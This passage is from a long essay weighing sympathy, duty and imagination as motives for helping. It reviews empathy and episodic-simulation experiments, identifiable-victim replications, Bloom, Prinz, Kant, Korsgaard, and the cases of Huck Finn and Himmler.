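Most of the participants were students in North America or Western Europe, and they usually learned about a single person. The woman with the newspaper may imagine less by default than someone in a laboratory with nothing else to read, so a deliberate effort to imagine might affect her more. Longer training in compassion has also increased helping in some experiments, though it involves much more than one sentence of instructions.

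Almost all of these results concern what people say they feel. Farrelly and Bennett, in *Empathy leads to increased online charitable behaviour when time is the currency*, instead measured how long people spent on a website where their efforts earned rice for charity. Inducing empathy increased that time, but so did inducing anger. Anger on behalf of hungry people may be a form of concern for them. If it isn't, the result suggests that concern is only one of several strong feelings that can make people help.

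### Imagining oneself helping

Batson's participants imagined how someone else felt. In newer experiments, people imagine themselves helping at a particular place and time, which psychologists call episodic simulation. If Hazlitt's theory is right, this should make them more likely to help. He thought that people act on ideas of a future they have to imagine, and someone who pictures herself handing over clean water has a much more definite idea of the good she could do.

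*Constructing Memory, Imagination, and Empathy* speculated in 2013 that vividly imagining helping someone might encourage people to help. A year later, *Episodic simulation and episodic memory can increase intentions to help others* (Gaesser and Schacter, 2014) reported three experiments in which it did, at least for people's intentions. Participants read about someone's trouble and then imagined helping that person, remembered helping someone in a similar situation, or did a control task. Both imagining and remembering made them more willing to help. Merely listing ways to help did not, so the effect can't come only from having helpful thoughts in mind. The effect in the central comparison was very large, at 1.32 standard deviations, but it came from just 15 people, and early results from small samples often shrink when studies are repeated.

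Gaesser, Keeler and Young (2018), in *Moral imagination*, tested whether the vividness of an imagined scene affects people's willingness to help. Participants read one-line stories about people who had lost their keys or were locked out of the house. For some stories, they spent a minute imagining helping the person somewhere they knew well, such as a room in a museum they had visited. For others, they imagined helping in a place they had never seen, such as an unfamiliar part of the Grand Canyon. In the control task, they tried to work out what kind of publication the story came from, based on its style.

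In the first experiment, with 30 people, willingness to help averaged 5.41 out of 7 after imagining a familiar place, 4.55 after imagining an unfamiliar one and 3.87 after the control task. The three conditions ranked in the same order in a second experiment, held online with 103 people. People imagined clearer and more detailed scenes when the place was familiar, and those who imagined the scene more vividly were generally more willing to help.

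The experimenters measured willingness by asking people how *likely* they would be to help. This is a weakness, because imagining any event tends to make it seem more likely. A participant who has spent a minute picturing herself finding someone's keys may raise her estimate without caring any more about that person. She may also guess what the experimenters hope to find, since each participant did all three tasks.

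The third experiment, with 100 people, is the most important because it involved money. After each story, participants decided how much of $1.50 to offer the person in need, knowing that one of their decisions, picked at random, would count. The people in the stories were invented, so the researchers sent the money to charities that help with similar problems. Participants gave about $0.99 after imagining a familiar place, $0.88 after an unfamiliar one and $0.70 after the control task.

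Imagining helping thus changed what people did, but less than it changed what they said. On scales from 0 to 100, imagining a familiar place raised stated willingness by about 35 points and donations by about 19. Vividness also predicted willingness but not donations, with which its correlations were only 0.10 and 0.08. There is therefore some support for the idea that people say they are more willing to help because they picture the scene more clearly, but hardly any evidence that they donate more for that reason.

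### Larger samples and smaller effects

Ryan, O'Connor and colleagues (2022), in *Episodic Simulation of Helping Behavior in Younger and Older Adults*, ran similar experiments online during the COVID-19 pandemic. Half of the stories were about everyday problems and half about new ones, such as running out of essentials because of panic buying. Among 200 people in the first study, willingness to help averaged 4.82 out of 7 after imagining helping and 4.65 after judging the story's style. The difference was 0.17 points, compared with more than 1.5 points for familiar places in Gaesser and colleagues' first experiment.

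One possible reason is that some online participants never did the imagining. In the second study, participants had to type what they imagined, and Ryan and colleagues removed 22 people who had done the wrong task most of the time. Among the remaining 189, the difference was somewhat larger (5.03 compared with 4.75) but still far smaller than in the earlier work. Imagining themselves helping seems to make people say they are more willing to help, but how much seems to depend heavily on how closely they follow the instructions, who they are and which situations they imagine.

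Familiarity itself may also make people more willing to help. *Effect of situation similarity on younger and older adults' episodic simulation* reports that people are more willing to help in situations like those they have been in themselves. Hazlitt, whose arm twitched when he saw someone else's bound up, would have expected this. The effect would make newspaper readers less willing to help the child in the flood, since few of them have ever been without clean water.

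### How much of the effect is concern?

If imagining helping works by making people care more, their concern should rise whenever their willingness to help does. *Episodic simulation and empathy in older adults* (Sawczak, McAndrews and colleagues, 2019) reports measurements of both in 28 young adults and 34 older ones. After reading each story, participants either imagined helping or listed words beginning with a given letter. When young adults imagined helping, their willingness rose from 4.40 to 5.21 out of 7 and their concern rose from 3.46 to 4.18. Older adults' willingness also rose, from 5.29 to 5.78, but the increase in their concern, from 4.19 to 4.42, was not statistically significant.

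At least in older adults, a rise in concern probably doesn't explain most of the rise in willingness to help. They already felt more concern than young adults after the word task, perhaps because they had more experience of such troubles and didn't need to picture a scene to care about the person in it.

In older adults, the effect of imagining helping also depends on the comparison task. In an earlier experiment by Gaesser's group, they were more willing to help after imagining it than after an unrelated task, but no more willing than after thinking about ways someone could help. Young adults were more willing after imagining than after either of the other tasks. For older adults, then, imagining the scene may add nothing to the effect of thinking about how to help.

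In the studies by Ryan and colleagues, participants who reported more emotional concern also tended to be more willing to help, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.68 depending on age and the type of story. But the measure of concern included feeling troubled and distressed as well as sympathetic and compassionate, so it mixed concern for the other person with what Batson would call personal distress. Participants may also have reported more concern because they had just said they would help.

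Perspective-taking seems to account for more. In the donation experiment by Gaesser and colleagues, imagining helping raised willingness to help by an average of about 29 points out of 100. Roughly 13 of those points were statistically associated with how much people had considered the other person's thoughts and feelings. This estimate is correlational because the researchers didn't vary perspective-taking separately. Considering someone's feelings is also not the same as being concerned about them. Gaesser and Schacter concluded that stronger emotion or more perspective-taking could not explain their results unless the vividness of the imagined event was also taken into account. These experiments don't reliably show what percentage of the effect comes from concern, but they make it unlikely that concern explains all of it.

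### Evidence from the brain

Sawczak and colleagues also tested 16 people who had had part of one temporal lobe removed to treat epilepsy. The removed part included the hippocampus, which people use to remember events and imagine new ones. Among 16 healthy people of similar age and education, imagining helping raised willingness to help from 4.67 to 5.76. Among the patients, willingness rose only from 5.22 to 5.42, a change too small to distinguish from chance, and their concern did not rise either.

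The patients started out more willing to help than the healthy participants, and imagining raised the healthy participants roughly to the patients' level or a little beyond it. The result therefore does not show that the patients were less kind. The surgeons had also removed the amygdala, which is important in emotion, so the hippocampus may not be responsible for the difference. The result suggests only that asking people to imagine helping increases their willingness less if they have difficulty imagining events. They may be quite willing to help for other reasons.

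Vividness again meant how vivid the scene seemed to the person imagining it. Both the patients and the older adults gave fewer specific details when they described what they had imagined, but people's own ratings of vividness predicted how willing they were to help, and the number of details did not.

Gaesser, Hirschfeld-Kroen and colleagues (2019), in *A role for the medial temporal lobe subsystem in guiding prosociality*, scanned 18 people while they read stories and then imagined helping, remembered helping or did one of two control tasks. One control task was to picture comments on a website suggesting how to help. Willingness to help averaged 5.47 out of 7 after imagining or remembering and 4.53 after the control tasks. But when people imagined or remembered helping, they were more willing to help in the stories for which their hippocampus was *less* active. The researchers had not predicted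 this, and suggested that the scenes that were easiest to construct had the most influence. People were indeed less willing to help when they had found the scene difficult to produce. This explanation is plausible, but it needs a new test because the researchers thought of it after seeing the results.

In a second experiment, with 19 people, Gaesser and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt the right temporoparietal junction, a brain region that people use to work out what others are thinking. Imagining helping still raised willingness to help, and the researchers concluded that the effect may not require this region. But the pulses lowered people's ratings of their own perspective-taking only in the control task, not when they imagined helping. The experiment therefore can't show whether imagining helping would still raise willingness if people didn't consider the other person's mind.

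The brain experiments studied what makes people say they would help, and none measured actual help. Only the donation experiment linked saying so to giving something up.

### Arguments about meat and charity

In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) tested whether an argument can change what people do, a question that would interest Nagel and Kant. They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or of giving to charity. Each group read a philosophy article, could watch a related video, and discussed the topic in small classes for 50 minutes.

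Afterwards, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Before the class, 52% of the purchases of $4.99 or more in each group included meat. Afterwards, this fell to 45% among those who had studied meat and stayed at 52% among the others.

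This is unusually good evidence about action because the students were buying their own lunch rather than answering a psychologist's questions, but it doesn't show how much meat they ate elsewhere. The researchers also gave students food vouchers, but too few students used them for any effect to be detectable. Students' opinions changed more than their purchases, which is consistent with the gap between willingness and donations in the experiments on imagining.

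The video may have changed the students' behaviour by upsetting them. In a follow-up, the same researchers gave 730 students an article by the philosopher James Rachels arguing for vegetarianism, and showed half of them footage from factory farms as well. The footage made no detectable difference to their opinions. Among 113 students with receipts, meat fell from 51% to 42% of the larger purchases, though the fall may have been greater for those who had seen the footage. So the argument probably has some effect without the footage. But an article about how farms treat animals can itself arouse feeling, and a student may eat less meat because classmates in the discussion disapproved of it.

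Even if the reasoning changed the students' behaviour, a Humean can explain the result. Most students presumably disliked cruelty to animals before the class, and they learned from the article that buying meat pays for it. They would then have acted on an old desire in light of a new belief, like a woman who stops donating when she learns that the relief agency is a fraud. To support Nagel, the researchers would have had to find students who showed no sign of caring about animals beforehand and changed their behaviour anyway.

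Matthew Lindauer and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, tested an argument against an emotional appeal. They used Peter Singer's argument that since you would wade into a shallow pond to save a drowning child, even if it ruined your clothes, you should be willing to give up as much to save a child far away. They added that people's tendency to favour nearby victims is a product of evolution and a poor guide to what matters. The emotional appeal showed a picture of a single child in need.

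Both appeals increased donations, and neither did significantly better than the other. Combining them did not work significantly better than using one alone, although Lindauer had predicted that it would. These results don't prove that the two appeals are equally effective, but they make it hard to maintain that only an emotional appeal can get people to give.

But the pond argument also involves feeling and imagination. Readers have to picture a drowning child and notice what they would do, and someone who felt nothing about that child might see no reason to accept the argument's first step. Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman organised a contest to find an argument that would persuade people to donate. The winning text, by Lindauer and Singer, also draws on feeling and imagination by describing children who are losing their sight to a disease that is cheap to prevent. People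 who read it offered to donate about $4 of a possible $10 bonus, compared with about $2.60 for people who read a control text. Such an argument may persuade people because it is sound, because it describes children in need, or because the two reinforce each other.

Recent evidence from people who already give a great deal suggests that feeling and reasoning both matter. Law (2026) compared 119 effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their donations, with 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger and 176 members of the general public. The effective altruists generally scored higher on reasoning and the organ donors on empathy. Across the groups, each ability independently predicted more impartial and effective helping on laboratory tasks. The study compared existing groups rather than testing the effect of an argument, so we can't tell whether reasoning made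 people more generous or whether certain generous people took up reasoning about how to give. But the organ donors and effective altruists had made real sacrifices for strangers, which few participants in experiments have to do.

The table compares the three kinds of experiment, separating what people reported from what they did.

| What researchers changed | What people reported | What people did | Main doubt |
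|---|---|---|---|
| Felt concern | Staying objective lowered concern by 0.45 standard deviations, while imagining the other's feelings raised it by 0.08 (McAuliffe and colleagues, 85 papers) | With easy escape, 10 of 11 women took Elaine's place if she seemed similar to them, and 2 of 11 if she did not (Batson, 44 women) | Very small groups in the escape experiments, and leaving may not end guilt or sadness |
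| Imagining oneself helping | Willingness rose by 1.5 points out of 7 for familiar places (Gaesser and colleagues, 30 people), but by 0.17 in a later study (Ryan and colleagues, 200 people) | People gave $0.88 to $0.99 out of $1.50, compared with $0.70 (Gaesser and colleagues, 100 people) | People may guess what the researchers expect, and vividness did not predict donations |
| Moral argument | 43% called eating factory-farmed meat unethical, compared with 29% (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 1,332 students assigned) | Meat fell from 52% to 45% of larger purchases (495 students with receipts), and an argument raised donations about as much as a picture did (Lindauer and colleagues) | The arguments may work partly through feeling, or through desires people already had |

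## Who is included: distance, numbers and group membership

In most of these experiments, people learned about one person in need and decided whether to help. The woman with the newspaper is in the same position if the article describes one child. But the flood may have left ten thousand children without clean water. They live far away, and she may have little in common with their families. Whether her concern comes from sympathy, duty or imagination may affect how many of them she cares about.

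### The case against relying on empathy

The psychologist Paul Bloom thinks people who want to do good should not rely on empathy, by which he means feeling what another person feels. Bloom (2017), in *Is empathy overrated?*, compares it to a spotlight, which leaves everything outside its beam dark and which people tend to point at those they already know or like. In *The trouble with empathy*, a Guernica interview, he adds that empathy makes people care more about a little girl stuck in a well than about climate change. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *The dark side of empathy*, instead of empathy he recommends compassion, which he describes as "a more distanced love and kindness and concern for others".

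The philosopher Jesse Prinz agrees with Hume that moral judgements consist of feelings, but he thinks Hume chose the wrong feelings and that the important ones are anger, disgust, guilt and admiration. Prinz (2011), in *Against Empathy*, argues that empathy aligns the feelings of two people who are close to each other, so using it to care about distant strangers is like trying to cross an ocean by bicycle. Anger can extend much further because it responds to a kind of action, such as genocide, and doesn't require feeling what the victims felt. Prinz calls Hume's general point of view "bad psychology", since people rarely adopt it and their empathy for those around them interferes when they try.

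This works better for genocide than for a flood. Unless officials neglected the dams, nobody has wronged the child, and the woman has nobody to be angry with. She might feel guilty about not donating, but only if she already thinks she ought to. Prinz also recommends working out which kinds of aid will do the most good in the long run. As a Humean, though, he can't expect the calculation to move her unless she cares about the result. He does allow some role for empathic concern.

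Prinz and Bloom both draw on an experiment by Batson and his colleagues. *Against Empathy* (Bloom, 2016) uses it to show that empathy can make people unfair. Participants heard an interview with Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was waiting for treatment to make her life more comfortable. They could move her into a group that would get help immediately, ahead of children who were needier or had waited longer. About three quarters of those told to imagine how Sheri felt moved her up, compared with about a third of those told to listen objectively. *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism* (Batson, 1995) also reports a second experiment, in which participants assigned pleasant and unpleasant tasks. Those who favoured the person they felt for agreed with the other participants that this was less fair.

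The instruction to be objective may explain part of the difference between the two groups, since McAuliffe found that it lowers concern below its usual level. The experiment is also a problem for Bloom's proposal. Batson uses "empathy" to mean empathic concern, which is close to what Bloom calls compassion. The people who moved Sheri up the list may not have shared her pain, but they cared about her and had heard nothing comparable from the other children. Compassion would have been fairer only if the participants had also felt it for children they had never heard, and Bloom needs something besides compassion to explain why they would.

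### One named child or millions of hungry people

The best-known support for Bloom's claim that empathy is insensitive to numbers comes from research on the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more to one particular person than to people described by statistics. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic tested the effect with real money in *Sympathy and callousness* (2006). In their first study, 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania each earned $5 for filling in a survey, then read a letter from Save the Children. Some letters showed a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali who faced severe hunger. Others gave figures, such as three million hungry people in Zambia. People gave an average of $2.83 after reading about Rokia and $1.17 after reading the figures.

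Small and colleagues then tried to make people more consistent by telling half of the participants that people usually react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. Those participants gave only $1.36 for Rokia, and the $1.26 they gave in response to the figures was no more than people gave without being told. In a later study, people gave $2.38 when they read about Rokia alone but $1.43 when the letter added the statistics. In another, people who had just answered questions about their feelings gave $2.34 for Rokia, while those who had just done arithmetic gave $1.19. Thinking seemed to make people treat the victims more equally by making them less generous.

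It is less clear that sympathy was responsible. In the first study, people who read about Rokia did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the figures. Participants may have thought that $5 could change one girl's life but would do nothing noticeable for three million people. Small and colleagues point out that people respond to proportions, so ten deaths in a village of 200 seem worse than ten deaths in a country of many millions.

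It is now doubtful that the identifiable victim effect exists. Lee and Feeley (2016) combined 41 results from 22 experiments and found a correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and giving. The largest studies found almost no effect. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, reanalysed the same results, corrected for unpublished experiments, and estimated the correlation at 0.002. However, Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* argues that their statistical method pulls estimates towards zero, so an estimate near zero doesn't prove that there is no effect.

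Maier and colleagues also repeated two of the studies about Rokia and found no difference between the named girl and the statistics. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications, lists this as a failed replication. Maier's participants, however, only said what they would give. Vu, Molho and colleagues (2023), in *Giving (in) to help an identified person*, used real payments in two experiments with 3,671 participants. In one, some people saw a child's name, age, nationality and photograph, while others learned only that the money would go to a child in need. When participants knew how their choice would affect the child, those who had seen the details were no more generous. Both groups were deciding about a single child, so this experiment doesn't directly test whether people neglect large groups.

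Psychologists use the term "compassion fade" for a decline in feeling and helping as the number of victims grows. In 2005, Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov found that people offered more for one sick child with a name and photograph than for eight such children. When other researchers repeated the experiment with 1,835 Americans, the number of children made no clear difference. Participants offered about $3 of an imaginary $5 either way. Many offered all $5, which may have partly hidden a difference.

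Meier's *Compassion for all* reports that campaigns for larger groups raise more money on the crowdfunding website GoFundMe. Visitors see several campaigns side by side, which may make them notice how many people each one would help. But larger groups also have more friends and relatives who might donate, so the difference need not come from strangers.

These results suggest that people may not care less about many victims than about one, but often don't care much more either. Bloom can still argue that our feelings don't respond to the number of victims, but he would find it harder to argue that a photograph of one child reliably makes people generous.

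### Feeling across group lines

The evidence that people feel less for members of other groups is somewhat better. Prinz cites a brain-imaging study by Xu and colleagues (2009), in which Chinese and white participants watched videos of a needle pricking people's faces. A brain region that responds to pain was more active when the face belonged to the participant's own racial group. Yet participants rated the pain as about equally bad for both groups. They may have recognised the other group's pain but responded to it less, or the difference in brain activity may have had little to do with concern.

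In the repeat of Kogut and Ritov's experiment, some participants read that the sick children were American and others that they were Russian. Those who read about Russian children were willing to give less, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and reported less concern for them. Americans may have particular attitudes to Russia, so the gap could be smaller for other countries. Still, the experiment found this gap but no clear effect of the number of children.

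Weisz and Cikara, in *Strategic Regulation of Empathy*, cite evidence that empathy for one's own side in a conflict can even increase hostility towards the other. If the woman's country were at war with the child's, sympathy for her own side's wounded soldiers might make her less willing to donate.

### Can people choose whom to feel for?

The psychologist Jamil Zaki argues that people partly choose when to empathise, and so help direct Bloom's spotlight. They avoid empathy when they expect it to be painful or expensive, and seek it when they want to be close to someone or to look kind. If he is right, people may feel little for distant strangers because they don't want to feel more, rather than because they are unable to.

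In an experiment by Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne (2011), people felt less compassion for eight child refugees from Darfur than for one, but only if they expected to be asked for money. In another experiment, the drop appeared only in people who were good at controlling their emotions. It disappeared when Cameron and Payne told people to let themselves feel whatever they felt. They concluded that people hold back their feelings because they expect a large group's needs to overwhelm them. Later researchers have had trouble finding the drop at all, so this explanation may apply only to some situations.

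People also avoid information that might oblige them to help. In experiments that Vu and colleagues review, participants choose between a payment that is best for them and one that leaves them with slightly less but gives another person much more. Some of them have to click a button to find out how the other person would fare. Clicking is free, but this group makes the generous choice 16 percentage points less often than the others. The woman can avoid such information by skipping foreign news.

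If people can weaken their feelings, they may also be able to strengthen them. Weisz and Cikara report that three months of loving-kindness meditation, in which people practise wishing others well, affected empathic concern, although other research has questioned such results. In experiments by Karina Schumann, Zaki and Carol Dweck (2014), people who had come to think of empathy as a skill they could develop tried harder to empathize when it was difficult, for instance by listening longer to someone of another race.

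In *Empathy, Emotion Regulation, and Moral Judgment*, Antti Kauppinen (2013) uses this kind of control to defend Hume and Adam Smith against Prinz. He accepts that people's immediate empathy is partial, but argues that this causes trouble when they have to agree with others about whom to praise and blame. Someone who empathises only with a beggar resents the rich man who walks past him, while someone who empathises only with the rich man may resent the beggar. To reach a judgement that both sides can accept, people have to feel less for those close to them and more for those who are distant or different. Kauppinen thinks they do this by looking at the situation as an impartial spectator would, and that with practice it becomes a habit.

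Kauppinen cites experiments with Israelis as evidence that people can regulate feelings in this way. The participants saw slides likely to make them angry with Palestinians, and those told to look at the slides coldly, as scientists would, reported less anger and more support for conciliatory policies. In a follow-up experiment, the effect lasted five months. This shows that people can calm a partisan feeling, but not that the Israelis came to feel more for Palestinians, which Kauppinen considers less likely.

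His theory also depends on people having a reason to correct their feelings, which he finds in the social pressure to agree with others. The woman's neighbours can put that pressure on her, but the child in the flood can't. Kauppinen is explaining moral judgement and doesn't claim to explain why people help. A follower of Hume can explain why she would take the trouble to feel more for the child only if she already cares about being fair or about distant children. Kant would say that she has a duty to cultivate the feeling.

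Kauppinen also concedes that empathy responds to individuals, so even a well-regulated feeling can't grow in proportion to the number of people affected. He suggests, following Smith, that people form general rules from cases they can empathise with and then apply them to other cases. Someone who has felt how bad thirst is for one child concludes that leaving any child thirsty is bad, and applies this rule to ten thousand children. The rule comes from feeling, but she doesn't need to feel anything for most of the children it covers.

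### Why duty applies to everyone with reason

In the *Groundwork*, Kant argued that rational nature is an end in itself. People can set purposes for themselves and judge whether those purposes are good. Anyone who regards her own existence as an end because she has this capacity has to regard everyone else who has it in the same way. A person doesn't lose the capacity by living in another country, speaking another language or being one of ten thousand. Kant thought the moral law would bind rational beings on other planets too.

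The duty doesn't require people to help everyone equally, though. In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant wrote that people can wish everyone well equally and still do more for some than for others without giving up the principle. The woman may therefore spend much more on her own daughter than on the child in the flood, but she must not tell herself that the other child's needs don't count.

Prejudice can also affect who seems to have a claim, even if people accept the principle. Small and colleagues suspect that deliberate thought does most good here. People often feel little for those of another nationality, race or class, but may realise on reflection that those people deserve help just as much. They cite one experiment on subsidies for AIDS treatment, in which liberals gave less help to patients whom they blamed for their illness, but only if another task was distracting them. Conservatives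 gave those patients less help whether or not they were distracted, so more thinking doesn't make everybody more inclusive.

### Infants and animals

Kant's principle is much harder to apply to beings who cannot reason. Suppose the child in the flood is a six-month-old baby. She wants milk but can't set herself a purpose or ask whether it is a good one. Kant regarded children as persons from the start, and argued that parents owe their children care because the parents brought them into the world without their consent. But this doesn't explain how a principle based on rational nature covers a baby. His followers can say that the baby will grow up to reason, but that reply doesn't cover a child who never will because of severe brain damage. Few of them would say that such a child has no claim to water.

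Kant accepted that his principle excludes animals. He called beings without reason "things", and held that people have duties *regarding* animals but none *to* them. He thought a man who treats his dog cruelly violates a duty to himself, because cruelty dulls his sympathy with suffering and so weakens a disposition that helps him treat other people well. Kant derived fairly demanding rules from this. People may kill animals only quickly and painlessly. They must not work animals beyond their strength or hurt them in experiments done out of mere curiosity, and they should be grateful to an old horse or dog for its long service.

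These rules would prevent a lot of cruelty, but they give the wrong reason for avoiding it. If kicking a dog makes a man callous towards people, this is presumably because the dog's pain resembles theirs, so it is odd to treat that pain as important only for its effect on his character. Someone who spares the dog to protect his own character isn't acting for the dog's sake, so he isn't showing moral concern for it.

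Hume had less trouble here, because anyone who can see that an animal is suffering can sympathise with it. In Batson's experiment about Kayla, the women felt more concern for a puppy than for a fellow student. But sympathy gives animals an insecure place, partly because most people find it easier to sympathise with a puppy than with a carp. In the *Enquiry*, Hume imagined creatures living among us who were rational but too weak to make us feel their resentment. He thought humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice.

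Korsgaard, in *Fellow Creatures* (2018), tries to bring animals into Kant's theory without giving up its basis in reason. In outline, she argues as follows:

1. When a person pursues something because it is good for her, she treats it as worth pursuing, and as something other people have reason to respect.
2. Much of what she pursues, such as food, comfort and freedom from pain, is good for her because she is a creature whose life can go well or badly. It would be good for her even if she couldn't reason.
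3. So she is committed to the view that what is good for such a creature matters.
4. Other animals are such creatures.
5. So she is committed to the view that what is good for them matters too.

Korsgaard distinguishes two things that Kant meant by an "end in itself". One is a being who can help make moral laws and be bound by them, which requires reason. The other is a being whose good counts morally. She thinks Kant was wrong to assume that moral laws can protect the good only of those who make them. The argument also covers babies, because milk is good for a baby whether or not she can reason. Korsgaard also regards a baby as the same individual who will later reason, at an early stage of life, rather than a different kind of being.

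A traditional Kantian can object to the third step that the woman treats her own comfort as important only because a rational being has chosen it. This is plausible for her career, but less so for a toothache, because she wants the pain to stop, and thinks it should, before she has made any choice about it. The consistent egoist who resists Nagel can resist this argument more easily, by denying the second half of step 1. Korsgaard's argument is therefore most effective against people who already accept that other people's interests count and have to explain why they stop there.

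### Imagining people one will never meet

Imagination can extend to people we have never seen and to those who cannot reason. A newspaper article or a novel can tell readers enough to imagine the situation of people in any country or century.

Imagining someone's situation doesn't guarantee understanding it correctly. Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley (2018) ran 25 experiments to test whether people understand others better when they try to take their perspective. Participants judged, for example, what someone was feeling from a photograph, whether a smile was genuine, whether someone was lying, or which activities their own husband or wife would enjoy. Taking the other person's perspective made no consistent difference to accuracy and, if anything, slightly reduced it overall, although most people expected it to help. It also sometimes made people more confident in their judgments.

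Participants who took the other person's perspective relied less on their own opinions, but the guesses they made instead were no better. In the last experiment, talking to the other person first made people more accurate, while taking that person's perspective did not, so the problem was mainly a lack of information. If people made mistakes about their own spouses, the woman will probably make more about a family in a country she has never visited. She may imagine that they want to leave the flooded town, when they want to stay and save their animals.

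This shows that concern based on imagination can lead to the wrong help. Relief workers can avoid this by asking the family. Imagining may still be useful for concern, because even an inaccurate picture of someone's life can make a person care about them. Thirst is also easier to guess than a husband's taste in films.

We can't ask an animal what its experience is like. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), Nagel pointed out that bats perceive the world largely by sonar, which is unlike any human sense. He could imagine having webbed arms and hanging upside down in an attic, but this would tell him only what it would be like for *him* to behave as a bat does. Someone who tries harder to imagine an animal's experience may only project more of her own feelings onto it. Many people take a chimpanzee's bared teeth for a smile, although chimpanzees often bare their teeth when they are frightened.

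Prinz notes that people can know that bats have sonar without simulating it. Similarly, someone can learn from a bat's behaviour and nervous system that a torn wing hurts it, and want to help, without any idea of what flying by sonar is like. Hazlitt could accept this, given how broadly he used the word "imagination". But a person who thinks only "this is bad for the bat" is no longer imagining the bat's point of view and is doing something much closer to what Korsgaard describes, recognising that the animal has a good of its own.

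### One child and ten thousand

Suppose the newspaper prints two versions of its article. One is about a single child, with her name and photograph, and the other is about ten thousand children who have no clean water. Both include an appeal for donations to the same relief agency.

If sympathy moves the woman, Hume would expect the photograph to affect her more, and she might give more to the one child than to the ten thousand. Cameron and Payne would add that the request for money could make her hold back her feelings about the larger group. The recent replications suggest that she would instead give about the same in both cases. That would still be strange, because ten thousand children need far more water than one. On any version of Hume's account, she will probably give more if the flood is in a neighbouring town.

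If duty moves her, the number of children and their distance from her should not make her care less about any of them. She should be at least as willing to give after reading the second article as after the first. It is harder to say how much *more* she should give. Kant held that persons have a dignity that has no price, so he could not add up the worth of ten thousand children. John Taurek argued in 1977 that numbers alone are no reason to save a larger group instead of a smaller one. Other philosophers reply that if a rescuer would toss a coin to choose between saving one child and saving another, and still tosses it when a third child could be saved along with one of them, he treats the third child as if she weren't there. This is a good reason for a Kantian to send the agency's boat to the larger group. It doesn't settle how much of her own money the woman should give, which Kant largely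 left to her judgement.

A reader who relies on imagination can do well by one child in a flood, even without a photograph, because the article she is reading describes the child's day. She can't do the same for ten thousand children. She may picture a crowd, or imagine one child and remind herself that there are 9,999 others. She can imagine roughly how bad the flood is for one of them, but she needs arithmetic to work out how bad it is altogether, and she will give more only if she cares about the total. Someone who does only the arithmetic may give generously but will have little idea what any of the children needs.

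## Which motive is reliable when feeling and principle conflict

Sympathy and duty would both lead the woman with the newspaper to help, though perhaps not equally. In other cases, a person's feelings favour one action and her principles another. *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) describes a sick child who clings to his mother and screams when she tries to hand him to the doctor. If she acted only on her feelings for him at that moment, she would keep the doctor away, and that might well be wrong. A motive is reliable if it leads people to act rightly in many different circumstances. Sympathy, principle and imagination can each fail to do so.

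### Helping a thief

In a 1981 paper about why Kant denied that sympathetic actions have moral worth, Barbara Herman describes an onlooker who helps a thief carry off his loot. Arpaly, in *Moral Worth*, defines an action's moral worth as the extent to which the person deserves praise or blame for it, which is separate from whether the action is right. Two people may give the same amount to Oxfam, one out of compassion and the other because her accountant advised it. Both do the right thing, but the first deserves more credit.

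In the version of Herman's example in Pomona College's course notes, an onlooker helps someone who is struggling with a heavy box of things stolen from an art museum. Herman doesn't claim that such mistakes are common. *Non-accidental rightness and the guise of the objectively good* quotes her as allowing that motives like sympathy may produce right actions with "any degree of regularity desired". She objects that the onlooker helps because someone is struggling, which gives him the same reason to help whether or not helping is right. When he does act rightly, it is because he happened to meet someone he should help. Someone who acts from duty helps because it is right, so Herman concludes that her acting rightly is no accident.

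In *Compassion and Sympathy as Moral Motivation*, Sverdlik replies that most sympathetic help isn't accidental in this way. Suppose a man consults his horoscope and gives $100 to the fourth person who enters the room, who happens to need it for medical care. His gift is right by accident. If he instead gives her the money because he sees that she needs treatment and can't pay for it, he is responding to the fact that makes his gift right. This answer is good for ordinary cases, but in the case of the box, the man's struggle isn't the most important fact. Sverdlik accepts that compassion needs limits. A juror who voted for whichever side she pitied more would reach the right verdict only by luck.

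Hume could add that a sympathetic man also feels for the public, which depends on rules of property. But he has to suspect a theft first, and so does a man who acts from duty. If the dutiful man asks whether he may help a stranger with a heavy box, he will answer yes. The Pomona notes make the general point that a motive is not the same as knowledge. For example, someone who thinks it her duty to relieve a famine may send so much food that she ruins the local farmers. A student on the course replied that people who badly want to do right will try harder to find out what is right. That seems true, and it gives duty some advantage if they don't already feel certain what is right.

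### Huck, Himmler and Edwards

Bennett was interested in people who are certain of bad principles. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck is travelling down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck grew up in Missouri, where everyone he knew regarded slaves as property. As Jim gets close to freedom, Huck's conscience torments him for wronging Jim's owner, who never did him any harm, and he sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. Jim calls after him that Huck is his only friend. When two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on the raft is black or white, Huck can't bring himself to betray Jim and says "white". He thinks he has been too weak to do the right thing.

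Bennett points out that all the arguments Huck can think of are for betraying Jim. Huck has only his feeling for his friend to set against them, and that feeling leads him to act rightly.

Bennett's second example is Heinrich Himmler, who as head of the SS was responsible for murdering millions of Jews. In a speech to SS generals, Himmler praised them for remaining decent after seeing hundreds of corpses lying side by side. Bennett takes him to mean that they should keep their human sympathies and act against them, and thinks Himmler did so too and suffered nausea and stomach convulsions as a result. The theologian Jonathan Edwards (1703–1758) seems to have had no such conflict. He held that everyone deserves eternal torment, though God spares some, and that the saints in heaven will rejoice when they see the damned suffer. Although Edwards tormented nobody, Bennett judges his morality to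 be even worse than Himmler's.

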